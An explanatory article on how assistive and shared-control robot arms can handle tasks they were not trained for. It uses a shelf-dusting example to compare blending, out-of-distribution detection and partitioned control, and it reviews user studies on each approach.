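# When a robot is asked to do a task it was not trained for: partial help or full teleoperation

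## The question and the choices open to the robot

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, often fixed to a wheelchair, that helps a person with a disability eat, pick things up or do other everyday tasks. The user can steer it directly, for example with a joystick, or share the steering with software that adds its own movements. Developers prepare that software for particular tasks, but there are many others to do at home. Roboticists have not settled what the arm should do when its user attempts one of these.

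*Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* (Matsumoto and Riek, 2022) gives the example of a person with a disability who wants to use a robot to dust a shelf, when the robot was trained only to help people pick up objects. The robot could still try to help, or it could do nothing by itself and leave the person to steer every movement.

An attempt may make the dusting easier or harder, so Matsumoto and Riek suggest that the decision may depend on how much risk an error would carry and how much risk the operator will tolerate. An error at the shelf would probably hurt nobody, but the arm might knock things over. The decision therefore depends on how delicate those things are and how comfortable the operator is with the chance of losing one. The same robot could need to act differently at a shelf of paperbacks than at a shelf of inherited china.

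Matsumoto and Riek's contrasting case comes from telemedicine, where a health worker examines a patient through a robot at the bedside. Suppose the robot was trained to read certain types of patient monitor, and the hospital then buys a new type. The robot may or may not read the new monitor correctly. Matsumoto and Riek think it should probably not try, since an error could harm the patient. They are more cautious here than in their other case, even though the new monitor is arguably a smaller departure from training, since the robot still has to read values off a screen. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not determine whether the robot should try a task. If it refused every unfamiliar task, it would also refuse some where its help would be harmless.

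This assumes that someone can judge the risk. A robot has little basis for estimating its performance on a task it has never tried, and in medicine the danger can change sharply with the patient's condition. Matsumoto and Riek infer that the person may sometimes be the better judge, but people misjudge robots too. In their factory example, a worker uses Baxter, an industrial robot, to hold up a component while attaching something underneath. A new model of the product slightly changes the part that Baxter grips. Most people would adapt easily, so the worker reasonably expects the robot to do the same, but it may not. The mistake is more serious because the worker is reaching under the load.

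The robot and the person can both be wrong, so Matsumoto and Riek want each to tell the other about their abilities and how they see the risk. The robot has to signal that it may not be able to help properly and how serious a failure would be. The person can tell the robot things it doesn't know, for instance that the vase is an heirloom. Matsumoto and Riek also caution that most people have no deep grasp of statistics, and that a badly designed message can overwhelm users or lead them to trust the robot too much.

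Their short discussion paper, written for a symposium, poses the question but tests no answers and gives no rule for how much risk is too much. The gap it describes remains open. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024. Assistive robots were the most common application, with 49 papers. They observe that existing work often relies on carefully controlled environments, and that early systems commonly assumed a known path or a fixed set of goals. Their recommendations for future research include robots that recognise what they do not know and defer to the human when uncertain.

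The same choice arises with household robots already on offer. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page, buyers of NEO, a humanoid robot, can schedule a company expert to guide it through any chore it does not yet know. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that anything beyond the most basic tasks needs a remote operator. 1X therefore hands the unfamiliar task to a human, which is one option in the shelf example, but the human is a company employee rather than the owner. This gets the shelf dusted but does little for a user who wants to do the dusting herself.

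### Teleoperation, shared control and policies

Teleoperation means steering a robot directly, for example with a joystick. In full teleoperation, the robot adds no movement of its own. In shared control, the user and the robot both determine the robot's movement. Many papers call this shared autonomy. In their review, Hagenow and colleagues trace "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to about twenty years later. Some researchers have tried to give the two terms separate meanings, but usage overlaps so much that the review treats them as one. Here, partial help means any contribution by the robot that leaves part of the task to the user.

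The robot's contribution comes from its policy, the learned or programmed rule it uses to pick its next movement. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a learned policy, trained on 45 human demonstrations of a task that involved opening a cupboard, putting a can inside and closing the door. The policy uses recent camera images and readings of the arm's position to plan a short run of movements. The robot carries out the first eight, and then the policy plans again.

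The policy will produce movements even when the current task doesn't resemble the demonstrations. If the cameras show a dusty shelf, those movements may have nothing to do with dusting. Researchers call such a case out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the robot's training data in its goal, movements, objects or situation. In the shelf task, the goal (a clean surface, with nothing picked up) and the sweeping movement are new, but a mug on the shelf may look just like the mugs in the training data.

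### Blending the two commands

When user and robot both issue commands, something has to combine them. The most direct method is a weighted average:

action = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. At 0 the arm does exactly what the user commands, which is full teleoperation; at 1 it follows its policy alone. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, used this formula to unify a range of earlier methods, from robots that take over near the end of a grasp to ones that only nudge the user away from obstacles. Smith and colleagues (2026) use the formula with the same meaning of α. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) instead multiplies the user's command by α, so a higher value means less help.

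Suppose the arm is holding a duster and the user pushes the joystick to sweep it along the shelf at 10 centimetres per second. A mug stands 6 centimetres behind the duster's path. The robot's policy, trained on picking things up, treats the movement as the start of a grasp and commands 10 centimetres per second straight back towards the mug. With α at 0.3, the duster moves along the shelf at 0.7 × 10 = 7 centimetres per second and towards the mug at 0.3 × 10 = 3 centimetres per second. After two seconds it has moved 14 centimetres along the shelf and 6 centimetres back, far enough to hit a mug standing at that point.

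The user can counter the robot's command. The last column of the table gives the speed the user would have to command away from the mug just to keep the duster on a straight line, if the robot's command stayed the same.

| Robot's share (α) | Speed along the shelf (cm/s) | Drift towards the mug (cm/s) | Counter-push needed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
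| 1 | 0 | 10 | no push is enough |

A higher α strengthens the robot's help when it is right, but also makes it harder for the user to overrule when it is wrong. The counter-push is 10 × α / (1 − α), which rises steeply as α nears 1. At 0.3, the user can correct the error with a modest push on the joystick. At 0.8, the correction must be four times as fast as the original sweep, which many joysticks would not allow.

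Dragan and Srinivasa proved a limited guarantee about blending. Unless the robot has full control and stands still, the arm can be permanently stuck only if the robot's command directly opposes whatever the user commands and α is exactly the value that makes the two cancel, which is 0.5 when the commands are equal and opposite. In every other case, some user input will move the arm, but the theorem does not guarantee that the movement will be easy or in the direction the user wants.

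Averaging can also turn two safe commands into an unsafe path, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out. If a vase stands in the middle of the shelf, and the user steers the duster in front of it while the robot steers behind it, equal shares send the duster into the vase. Setting α to 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily halve the risk of either extreme, and can be worse than both.

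The formula also doesn't specify how to set α, which *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) calls the challenging part. The right value depends on the task, the user's skill, intention and preferences, and the uncertainty of the robot's policy. After a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa likewise concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that α should vary with the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even from user to user.

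α can also change during a task without anyone setting its values in advance. Smith and colleagues built a system that recalculates α at every time step while a person is correcting the robot. It lowers the robot's share when the two commands point in different directions, when the camera view is far from anything in the training data, or when the person pushes hard. It does this separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely control all of them at once. The system was designed to collect better training data, so the results do not establish how well such a scheme would serve a disabled user at home.

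### From full teleoperation to the robot alone

At one end of the range, with α at 0, the user guides the duster along the shelf and lifts it around each object. This is slow and tiring, especially when the joystick moves only a few of the arm's joints or directions at a time. But it leaves every decision to the user, who is the only one who understands the task. Dragan and Srinivasa note in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* that the user knows to be more careful near a glass of water than near a box of tissues, while the robot may not.

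With weak partial help, the user's command still dominates. A robot share (α) of 0.2 or 0.3 could reduce the shake in a sweep if the robot correctly predicted where the sweep was going. The user could override this help with a light push. Dragan and Srinivasa call help timid when α stays small even though the robot is confident in its prediction, meaning it estimates that its help is likely to fit what the user wants.

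The robot can give weak help without averaging its commands with the user's. It can hold the duster level while the user steers it from side to side. Dragan and Srinivasa cite an earlier system in which the robot controlled the tilt of a cylinder while a person inserted it into a socket. The robot can also leave the user's commands unchanged until a collision is otherwise inevitable, an approach that *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classes as indirect blending. Neither kind of help requires a policy for dusting, and a robot that can locate the vase can stop short of it without any model of what the duster is for.

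The robot and user can also take turns, which engineers call traded control. Dusting the shelf starts with picking up the duster, and this robot was trained only to pick up objects. It could take a large share of control while picking up the duster, then drop to 0 while the user does the sweeping. A household task usually has several steps, and the robot may be untrained for only some of them. Matsumoto and Riek's choice between helping and doing nothing is reasonable for the task as a whole, but it can also be made for each step.

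Strong partial help gives the robot more control than the user. With α at 0.8, the robot sweeps the shelf according to its own prediction and the user corrects it. If the prediction is right, this saves the user most of the effort. If it is wrong, the user has to work against the arm to control the duster (the third row of the table). In Dragan and Srinivasa's eight-person study, strong help from a wrong policy had the largest negative effect of any combination. Dragan and Srinivasa call help aggressive when α is large even though the robot has little confidence in its prediction.

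When α is 1, the robot has full control, and the user asks it to clean the shelf and watches. The joystick can no longer correct the robot's movements, so the user can intervene only with a stop button, if the arm has one. A robot trained only to pick things up might lift the mug successfully but leave the dust on the shelf.

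## Recognising that a task is outside the robot's training

### Four ways for a task to be unfamiliar

The robot can choose between helping and handing over control only if something signals that the task is unfamiliar. The goal, movements, objects or surroundings may be new, and the user's steering can also bring the arm into a state the training data never covered. A detector that catches one of these may miss the others.

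A robot trained only to reach for a notepad and a roll of tape faces a new goal when the user reaches for a cup. Opening a drawer also requires a new movement, because the arm has to pull along a particular path after reaching the handle. Changes to objects and surroundings are more varied, and *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts them by whether they affect what the robot sees, how the instruction describes the task, or how the robot has to move. Repainting the shelf changes only what the robot sees, while a new object can change all three.

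The robot can end up in an unfamiliar state even during a familiar task. For example, the user might steer the arm behind a mug that it has only approached from the front. The robot then has the right goal but no training example of how to reach it from that position.

Dusting has a new goal and a new movement, and probably a new object, the duster. A user who moves the duster between ornaments will soon put the arm in positions that no pick-up demonstration included. Picking up the duster is still familiar, so a detector that labelled the whole chore either familiar or unfamiliar would be wrong about part of it.

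The robot can check whether a task is outside its training at two points. Before it moves, it can compare the request with what it has learned to do. Once the user is steering, it can check whether the user's commands fit any task it has learned.

### Checking the request before the arm moves

A robot that keeps a list of its tasks can first check the list and find that "dust the shelf" is not on it. Many newer robots have no such list. They run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, large models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models hold still when the instruction gives them nothing they can do.

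Six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on the stove. Each condition had 200 episodes, with the same starting arrangements of objects and the same random seeds, so only the instruction changed. It could be empty, vague ("do something") or nonsense ("xxx"), or it could name an object that wasn't in the kitchen or an impossible action, such as painting the cabinet red. In the wrong-task condition, the instruction was valid but belonged to a different task from the one the arrangement was designed for. An episode counted as a non-start only if the arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position, touched nothing and completed nothing.

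When given an empty instruction, all six checkpoints moved the robot in every episode. Five often completed a task nobody had requested.

| Checkpoint | Unrequested task completed: empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (further trained for the study) | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (official) | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
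| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

SmolVLA's low figures don't mean that it waited. With an empty instruction, its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes.

Jang and colleagues gave impossible and wrong-task instructions only to the two GR00T checkpoints. Given a wrong-task instruction, the checkpoints completed the task it named in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, so they were responding to the words. Given an impossible instruction, neither held still in any of 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0%. Jang and colleagues trace the failure to hold still to the training data, which pairs every instruction with a demonstrated movement and none with an example of holding still.

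"Dust the shelf" is a well-formed instruction about objects that are present, so it most resembles the impossible instructions, although the arm could physically dust. Nothing in these results suggests that a model would hold still because it had never learned to dust, and it might pick up the mug instead.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction never kept the arm still, and it cut SmolVLA's success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The next was a gate that has the model generate two movement plans from the same camera images, one with the real instruction and one with an empty instruction. If the plans differ by no more than the model's usual random variation, the arm holds still. For five checkpoints, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of episodes with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, and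 wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. It failed with π0.5, where it blocked 22.0% of valid instructions and let the arm move in 34.0% of episodes with the instruction "xxx".

They also retrained one GR00T model three times on data in which some instructions specified no task and the correct response was to hold still. The retrained models learned to recognise such instructions, and completed no task in 1,800 episodes with empty, vague or nonsense instructions. The arm still drifted in many of these episodes, and how often varied widely between training runs. The models did not learn to tell whether an instruction could be carried out. When the instruction named a missing object, they completed some other task 66–70% of the time, about as often as without the retraining.

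The gate would probably not stop a request to dust either. Jang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that it may measure only whether the instruction changes the first movement, and a new verb could easily do that. They ran it only on valid, empty, vague and nonsense instructions. Their evidence also comes from one simulated kitchen with no dangerous tasks, so it shows how often the models acted without a valid request, but not how often this would cause harm. The evidence is still a good reason for a developer to put the check for unfamiliar tasks outside the model.

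### Checking the user's steering against known tasks

A user with a joystick may never state the task, so the robot must infer it from the steering alone. Many shared-control systems use the steering to estimate which of several known goals the user wants. This method can fail badly when the user's real goal is not one of them.

Suppose the robot knows two goals, reaching for a mug and reaching for a bottle, but the user is steering it to dust. A user reaching for the mug would steer this way with probability 0.0002, and a user reaching for the bottle with probability 0.00001. If the robot assumes that one of the two goals must be right, it divides each probability by their sum and arrives at 95% for the mug, even though that goal hardly explains the steering.

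Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, proposed scoring each known task separately, so that all of them can score badly at once. Their system, CASA, asks how much the user's path has wasted if the task in question were the real one. The wasted cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish from here, minus the cost of the best path from the start. For reaching a mug, the cost could be the distance to the mug, added up over the path. The score is then:

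score = (time steps × dimensions of the command) / (2 × (λ + wasted cost))

The positive constant λ keeps the score finite when the path is perfect. Dividing by time allows for the fact that even a good user is slightly inefficient at every step. CASA takes the most likely task and sets the robot's share of control, α, to 1 − 1/score, or to 0 if the score is 1 or less.

With ten time steps, three dimensions and λ = 1, a user who reaches for the mug a little clumsily might waste 2 units, which gives 30 / 6 = 5 and an α of 0.8. A user who sweeps a duster past the mug might waste 20 units, which gives 30 / 42, or about 0.7. Because this is below 1, α is 0 and the user has full teleoperation.

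In a simulated test with an unknown goal, a method that relied on the relative probabilities of the known goals quickly gave the robot full control, while CASA's scores stayed low enough to leave the user in charge. Zurek and colleagues then had 11 people use a keyboard to steer a simulated arm, first to an unknown goal and then through an unknown pouring task. With CASA, people used significantly less effort and made smaller errors than with a conventional blending system, and they did about as well as with no help. The conventional system often moved the arm more smoothly during the pouring task, but only because it pulled people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.

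The score measures how far the steering departs from an efficient path, so a user's tremor could make a familiar task look new. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an operator whose input is extremely noisy could appear to be attempting a new task. Their participants were mostly young people with technical backgrounds, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen among disabled users.

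### How SARI sets the robot's share

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares the user's steering with recordings of past interactions instead of using a list of tasks. Its system has three neural networks.

The first, the encoder, takes the arm's states and the user's commands so far and compresses them into a few numbers that stand for the task. It leaves out the robot's own commands because otherwise a robot already heading for the mug could count its own movement as evidence that the user wants the mug.

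The policy takes those numbers and the arm's current state and outputs the robot's next command. Jonnavittula and colleagues train the policy and the encoder together on snippets of past interactions, reducing the squared difference between the command the networks predict and the one the user actually gave next. The robot's help therefore imitates how this user did the task before.

But the encoder and policy produce a command for any steering, familiar or not, so a third network, the discriminator, determines how much weight that command gets. It learns from real recordings and from distorted copies that stand in for unfamiliar behaviour. Each copy is made by bending a recorded path so that its start, end and shape all change. During a task, the discriminator takes the arm's current state and the user's latest command as input, and its output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, becomes α. This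 value moves towards 1 when the steering resembles the recordings and towards 0 when it is unfamiliar.

In the shelf example, the reach for the duster would look like many earlier grasps, so α should be high. It should drop when the sweeping starts, but could rise again briefly if the duster passes a mug the way the arm usually approaches one. Because the experiments described the arm's state by its own position, without camera images, a new vase on the shelf would not affect the discriminator's output unless it changed how the user steered.

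Jonnavittula and colleagues also worked out how far off the arm could end up if the discriminator failed. Their model assumes that user and robot each command a speed proportional to the distance left to their goal. If α is stuck at its upper limit, the arm settles at an error of no more than:

upper limit on α × distance between the new goal and the known goal

If the user wants a spot 20 centimetres from a known mug position and the limit is 0.6, the arm could stop 12 centimetres short. In simulations, the measured error was smaller. The discriminator usually detects goals that are far from any known goal, so the hardest case is a new goal close to a known one.

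### What SARI did with real users

In the first of two main studies, ten people without disabilities used a joystick to steer a robot arm through two new tasks, reaching a cup and opening a drawer. They did each task nine times, and Jonnavittula and colleagues retrained SARI after every three attempts. The researchers measured effort as the time a person spent steering, divided by the average time the task took. At first, participants had to guide the arm all the way. Their effort fell as SARI learned from three and then six repetitions. After six, effort on the drawer task was significantly lower than with unaided steering.

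The drawer task also shows what can happen when a system fails to recognise an unfamiliar task. Jonnavittula and colleagues tried it with an older type of system whose only possible goals were a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad lay next to the drawer, so the robot at first helped in roughly the right direction. When the user turned towards the drawer, the system kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck between the two commands. SARI opened the drawer, but it had already learned from six repetitions, so its success doesn't show that it can recognise a new task.

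The second study tested that ability. Ten other participants without disabilities dropped a lemon into a pan, poured from a can of soup into the pan, and stirred with a spatula. The robot had learned only the lemon task when they poured, and both the lemon and pouring tasks when they stirred. Each person tried every task three times with SARI, with CASA and with no help. The researchers limited α to 0.6 so that the user could always overrule the robot.

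On the unknown tasks, CASA's average α stayed close to that limit, and participants took significantly longer with it than without help. By the same calculation as in the shelf example, when α is 0.6 the user must push back at 15 centimetres per second to cancel a wrong command of 10. SARI's average α was much lower, and it returned control to the user. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

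This is hard to reconcile with Zurek and colleagues' study, in which CASA did hand back control. However, Jonnavittula and colleagues built their own version of CASA, which learned a cost function for each task from demonstrations and took over eight hours to train per model. Their tasks also overlapped, since the lemon and the soup both had to go to the middle of the same pan. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but neither study tests them separately. It is safer to conclude that a detector can work on clearly separate tasks and fail on similar ones. SARI may well have its own limits. When Jonnavittula and colleagues taught it up to eight kitchen skills, its help got worse as the number grew, partly because different skills passed through similar arm positions.

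In the pilot, one disabled person who uses robot arms daily steered the robot remotely for an hour, watching a video feed and pressing on-screen buttons with a wheelchair joystick. SARI and CASA both reduced the time spent steering, and SARI opposed the user less. But the robot already knew both tasks, so whether SARI can recognise an unfamiliar task from a disabled user's steering remains untested.

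### Why the policy's own uncertainty is a poor alarm

A policy's uncertainty may not be able to replace a separate discriminator, because the policy can also be uncertain about a task it knows. Jonnavittula and colleagues tested a system that samples its policy several times and reduces its help when the samples disagree. A simulated user lifted a glass, a task the robot had seen five times. Small deviations from the earlier attempts made the samples disagree, so the robot rarely helped.

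The same kind of alarm can also come too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which a software agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in testing, where the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask a mentor, a second agent trained on the new levels, what move to make next.

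Five triggers made the agent ask its mentor for help based on how uncertain it was about its next action. All five improved on having no mentor, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than these triggers. Triggers that detected unusual images, or unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation of the image, did about as well as asking at random.

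The likely reason is that the agent had never needed to represent the coin, since running right was enough to win. To check this, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The helper that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins were often found.

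Training a robot only to pick things up does just as little to make it represent dust, so its internal state may look normal at a dusty shelf. CoinRun is a simple game and its agent was small, so the parallel is suggestive at best. A vision-language-action model has seen far more varied images and may well represent dust, but Jang and colleagues' results show that it might still start the task. When to ask for help has since become a research problem of its own, and Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) released a set of test environments for it in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*.

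### Missed tasks and false alarms

A detector can miss an unfamiliar task, so that the robot helps with the wrong thing. It can also mistake a task the robot knows for an unfamiliar one, and the robot then withdraws its help.

A missed task may not be obvious to the user at first. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) notes that people cannot tell that a robot has misread them until its movement diverges significantly from what they want. At the shelf, with α at 0.3, the duster is 3 centimetres off its line after one second, which the user could easily blame on an unsteady hand. Later the arm starts to feel as if it is resisting, and the user has to keep correcting it. In the worst case it stops altogether, as it did at the drawer. Sometimes the only sign is lost time. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a system that kept trying to infer a known goal took longer on unfamiliar tasks.

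After a false alarm under SARI or CASA, the arm still moves, but the help fades and the user has to steer through a task that the robot has done for them before. The user can't tell from the arm's behaviour whether the robot has failed to recognise the task or is right to hold back. With Jang and colleagues' gate, a false alarm keeps the arm still for the whole episode, even though the instruction was valid.

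A stricter detector misses fewer unfamiliar tasks but raises more false alarms. With π0.5, the measurements for valid and nonsense instructions overlapped, so no detector setting could have eliminated both kinds of error.

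## Choosing what kind of help to offer, and how much

A robot that recognises dusting as unfamiliar can still be useful, because some kinds of help require little knowledge of the task. Keeping the duster steady requires less knowledge than guiding it to the right place, which requires less than sweeping the shelf without the user. The more a kind of help depends on knowing the user's goal, the more it can get in the way when the robot has the goal wrong.

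### Help that leaves the goal to the user

Wiping a surface requires putting the cloth in the right place, but rarely requires an exact wrist angle. In *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation*, Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher (2023) call this slack a tolerance, meaning how far a tool's position or rotation can be off without spoiling the task.

In their experiment, a robot arm copied the movements of the user's hand. A hand can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, and the usual approach is to copy all six movements as exactly as possible. The arm can't always do this because its joints differ from a human's, so its movements become jerky or inaccurate. Wang and colleagues' system gives each of the six its own tolerance. Where the tolerance is zero, the arm tries to match the user exactly. Where any value would do, it moves freely, and where a limited range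 is acceptable, it stays within that range and aims for the user's value. It uses this freedom to move smoothly and keep its joints away from their limits.

Twenty people recruited on a university campus tried five tasks with and without this help. In the task most like dusting, they had up to 60 seconds to move a round eraser along a back-and-forth path on a virtual whiteboard. The robot could spin the eraser about its own axis but otherwise had to follow the user. This help cut the average position error from 9.3 to 2.5 centimetres, and the area left unerased from about 0.03 to 0.01 square metres. People used nearly all of their time either way, so the help left the board cleaner but saved little time. Writing letters also improved significantly, but posting an envelope, carrying a full cup and pouring did not.

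Participants felt more in control when the robot did not copy their movements exactly. Their average rating for control rose from 4.1 to 5.5, their workload score fell from 48 to 34, and 18 of the 20 preferred the help. This makes sense because spinning a round eraser does not affect the user's task, and with the help, the eraser goes where the user's hand goes.

At the shelf, the user could choose every stroke of a round-headed duster while the robot chose how to spin it. The robot would not need to be told that the aim was to remove dust, but it would need the tolerances, which Wang and colleagues set by hand for each task. A tolerance can also change along the shelf, since tilting the handle by 30 degrees is harmless over bare wood but might do damage beside a vase.

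Their participants also had an advantage over many users of assistive arms, because they could move a stylus or hand-held controller in all six ways at once, which a wheelchair joystick does not allow. They were in the same room as the robot, and Wang and colleagues expect that people watching through a camera, or with a delay, may find the robot's adjustments more disturbing.

### Dividing the directions of movement

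The robot can take over more of the work if the user controls some directions of movement and the robot controls the rest. Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues call this partitioned control in *Imagining In-distribution States* (2024). Unlike blending, it keeps both the user's and the robot's commands at full strength, each in its own directions. But the robot needs a policy that gets its part of the movement right.

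In their example, a woman has a robot arm that often carries cups of tea for her. She wants to water her flowers, so she has the arm carry a cup of water over the flower bed while she turns its wrist to pour. The arm can carry a cup, but its training penalised spilling, so a tilted cup is out of distribution and the arm may start to move erratically. She has only seen it succeed, so she has no reason to expect this.

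Dusting could work similarly. The robot would carry the duster from one end of the shelf to the other, as it would carry any object, while the user controlled the duster's height and tilt.

Sheidlower and colleagues' algorithm, Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions (IODA), tries to keep the robot's part of the movement predictable:

1. Before the robot is used, developers record its states during successful runs and train a detector on them.
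2. At each step of the new task, the detector checks whether the robot's current state is unlike those recordings.
3. If it is, IODA finds the nearest recorded state and gives that to the policy in place of the real one. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that describe the two states.
4. The policy chooses its action as if the robot were in the recorded state. The arm carries out that action together with the user's command, starting from where it really is.

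Suppose the arm is 40 centimetres along the shelf and the user has tilted the duster by 60 degrees. A recorded state at 40 centimetres with no tilt differs by 0 + 60 = 60. Another at 10 centimetres with a tilt of 5 degrees differs by 30 + 55 = 85. IODA picks the first, which is nearer, and the arm continues along the shelf as if nobody had tilted the duster. The sum mixes centimetres with degrees, so changing the units could change which state is nearest.

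IODA is based on the assumption that people in a situation they haven't seen before expect the robot to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that measuring similarity as a distance between numbers may not capture what a person finds similar.

They tested IODA with 18 people, 13 of them aged 18 to 24. Each participant practised steering a robot arm for up to three minutes and watched it carry a cup of beads to three places. The arm then carried a cup along a row of five containers, which stood for flowers, while the participant controlled only the rotation of its wrist. They had one minute to pour as many beads as possible, as evenly as possible. Everyone did this once under each of three conditions, in varying order:

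- The unaltered policy received the robot's real state throughout.
- The stopping robot used the same policy but stopped moving along its path whenever beads were spilling.
- IODA replaced unfamiliar states with the nearest familiar one.

A perfect pour put 68 grams in each container. The pouring error was the total shortfall across containers. For example, if three containers were full and the other two held 40 and 20 grams, the error was 28 + 48 = 76 grams. Participants also rated how well the robot's behaviour matched their expectations.

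IODA did better than both alternatives on both measures. The table gives the p-value and Bayes factor for each comparison. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the two conditions differ than if they don't.

| Comparison | Matching expectations | Pouring error |
|---|---|---|
| IODA against the unaltered policy | p ≈ 0.0, Bayes factor above 10,000 | p ≈ 0.0, Bayes factor above 10,000 |
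| IODA against the stopping robot | p ≈ 0.006, Bayes factor 7.1 | p ≈ 0.020, Bayes factor 3.0 |

The advantage over the unaltered policy is very large. When participants turned the wrist, that policy began to move the cup away from them instead of along the flowers. Five of the 18 worked out that they could wait until the cup was almost at the far end and pour as it moved back, but most of those five needed nearly the whole minute to do so.

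The advantage over the stopping robot is much less certain, especially for pouring. Many participants worked out how that robot behaved through trial and error, though the task still took them longer. Sheidlower and colleagues also analysed the results as if each condition had different participants, although everyone did all three.

Stopping in an unfamiliar state can leave a task unfinished, though it seems cautious. In the pouring task, a robot that stopped mid-pour could leave most of the beads in one or two containers. Similarly, a duster that stopped whenever the user tilted it would be safe but nearly useless. Stopping still matched expectations better than the unaltered policy did (p ≈ 0.01).

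IODA has its own risk because it hides the real state from the policy. This is harmless if the only unusual thing is a tilt the user intended, but if it is a vase in the arm's path, the nearest familiar state may not include the vase. An arm using IODA would therefore need a separate collision check that always used the real state.

Sheidlower and colleagues also found a strong correlation between how well the robot met people's expectations and how well they poured. They take this as evidence that predictable robots help people perform better. But pouring badly could also partly explain the correlation, since people who had just done so may have been quicker to say that the robot surprised them.

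### Helping towards several possible goals

Many systems that blend the user's commands with the robot's first predict a single goal, and help only once that goal seems likely enough. On a crowded shelf, that may not happen until the task is nearly over. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) observed in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that some movements are useful whichever goal the user has. If a mug and a glass stand side by side at the back of the shelf, the arm has to move forward to reach either.

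Their method gives every known goal a probability, which it updates from the user's commands. Then it looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after this movement)

An exact solution would also have to account for what the robot might learn from the user later, which would take too long to compute. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the user's goal will become clear at the next step. This lets the robot update its help 50 times a second.

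Suppose the mug and the glass are both 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, the mug 10 centimetres to the left and the glass 10 centimetres to the right. If they are equally likely to be the goal, the sideways pulls cancel and the arm moves straight ahead at 95% of the speed it would use for a single goal. If the mug's probability rises to 80%, the arm keeps that forward speed and also moves left at 19% of the single-goal speed. A system that waited until it was confident of the goal would have given no help at the start.

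Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending in two studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used joysticks to grasp objects from a table. They were faster and steered less with the new method, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though the preference was not statistically significant. One participant recognised that the new method was faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

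In the second, harder task, people without disabilities used a two-axis joystick to line up a fork, held by a commercially available assistive arm, with one of three bites of food. They had to switch between three control modes to move the arm in every direction. With the new method, the 22 people included in the analysis succeeded more often and took less time than with blending or full teleoperation, and eight never had to switch modes. Blending was not significantly faster than full teleoperation. It could not confidently identify the goal 69% of the time, and the hardest part, turning the fork to face down, came at the start, before blending had begun to help.

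This time participants ranked the new method above blending. On average, they also ranked full teleoperation above both blending and a fully autonomous robot, but these differences were not statistically significant. The autonomous robot was the fastest, but it chose each bite for the participants, and one complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

The method's main strength becomes a weakness in dusting, because if its only goals are the mug and the glass, it will pull the duster towards the back of the shelf while the user is trying to sweep along it. Blending with a confidence threshold would at least do nothing until the robot's confidence reached that threshold. In the feeding study, when the robot had located a bite slightly wrongly, it similarly kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot against the user's steering. The method is better suited to picking up the duster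 from among other objects, because that goal is on the robot's list.

Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA) instead leaves the user's command unchanged unless the robot's own action has a higher expected score. An ordinary stroke of the duster should then go through, and the robot would step in only for something like a slip. But if the robot learned to score actions from picking things up, a good stroke past the mug could score badly, and the robot would override it.

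### Help from large pretrained models

A large pretrained model may contain knowledge of what a duster is for, even if the robot has never used one. In *CASPER* (2025), Liu, Shah and colleagues use such knowledge to guess what the user is trying to do. Their system relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text.

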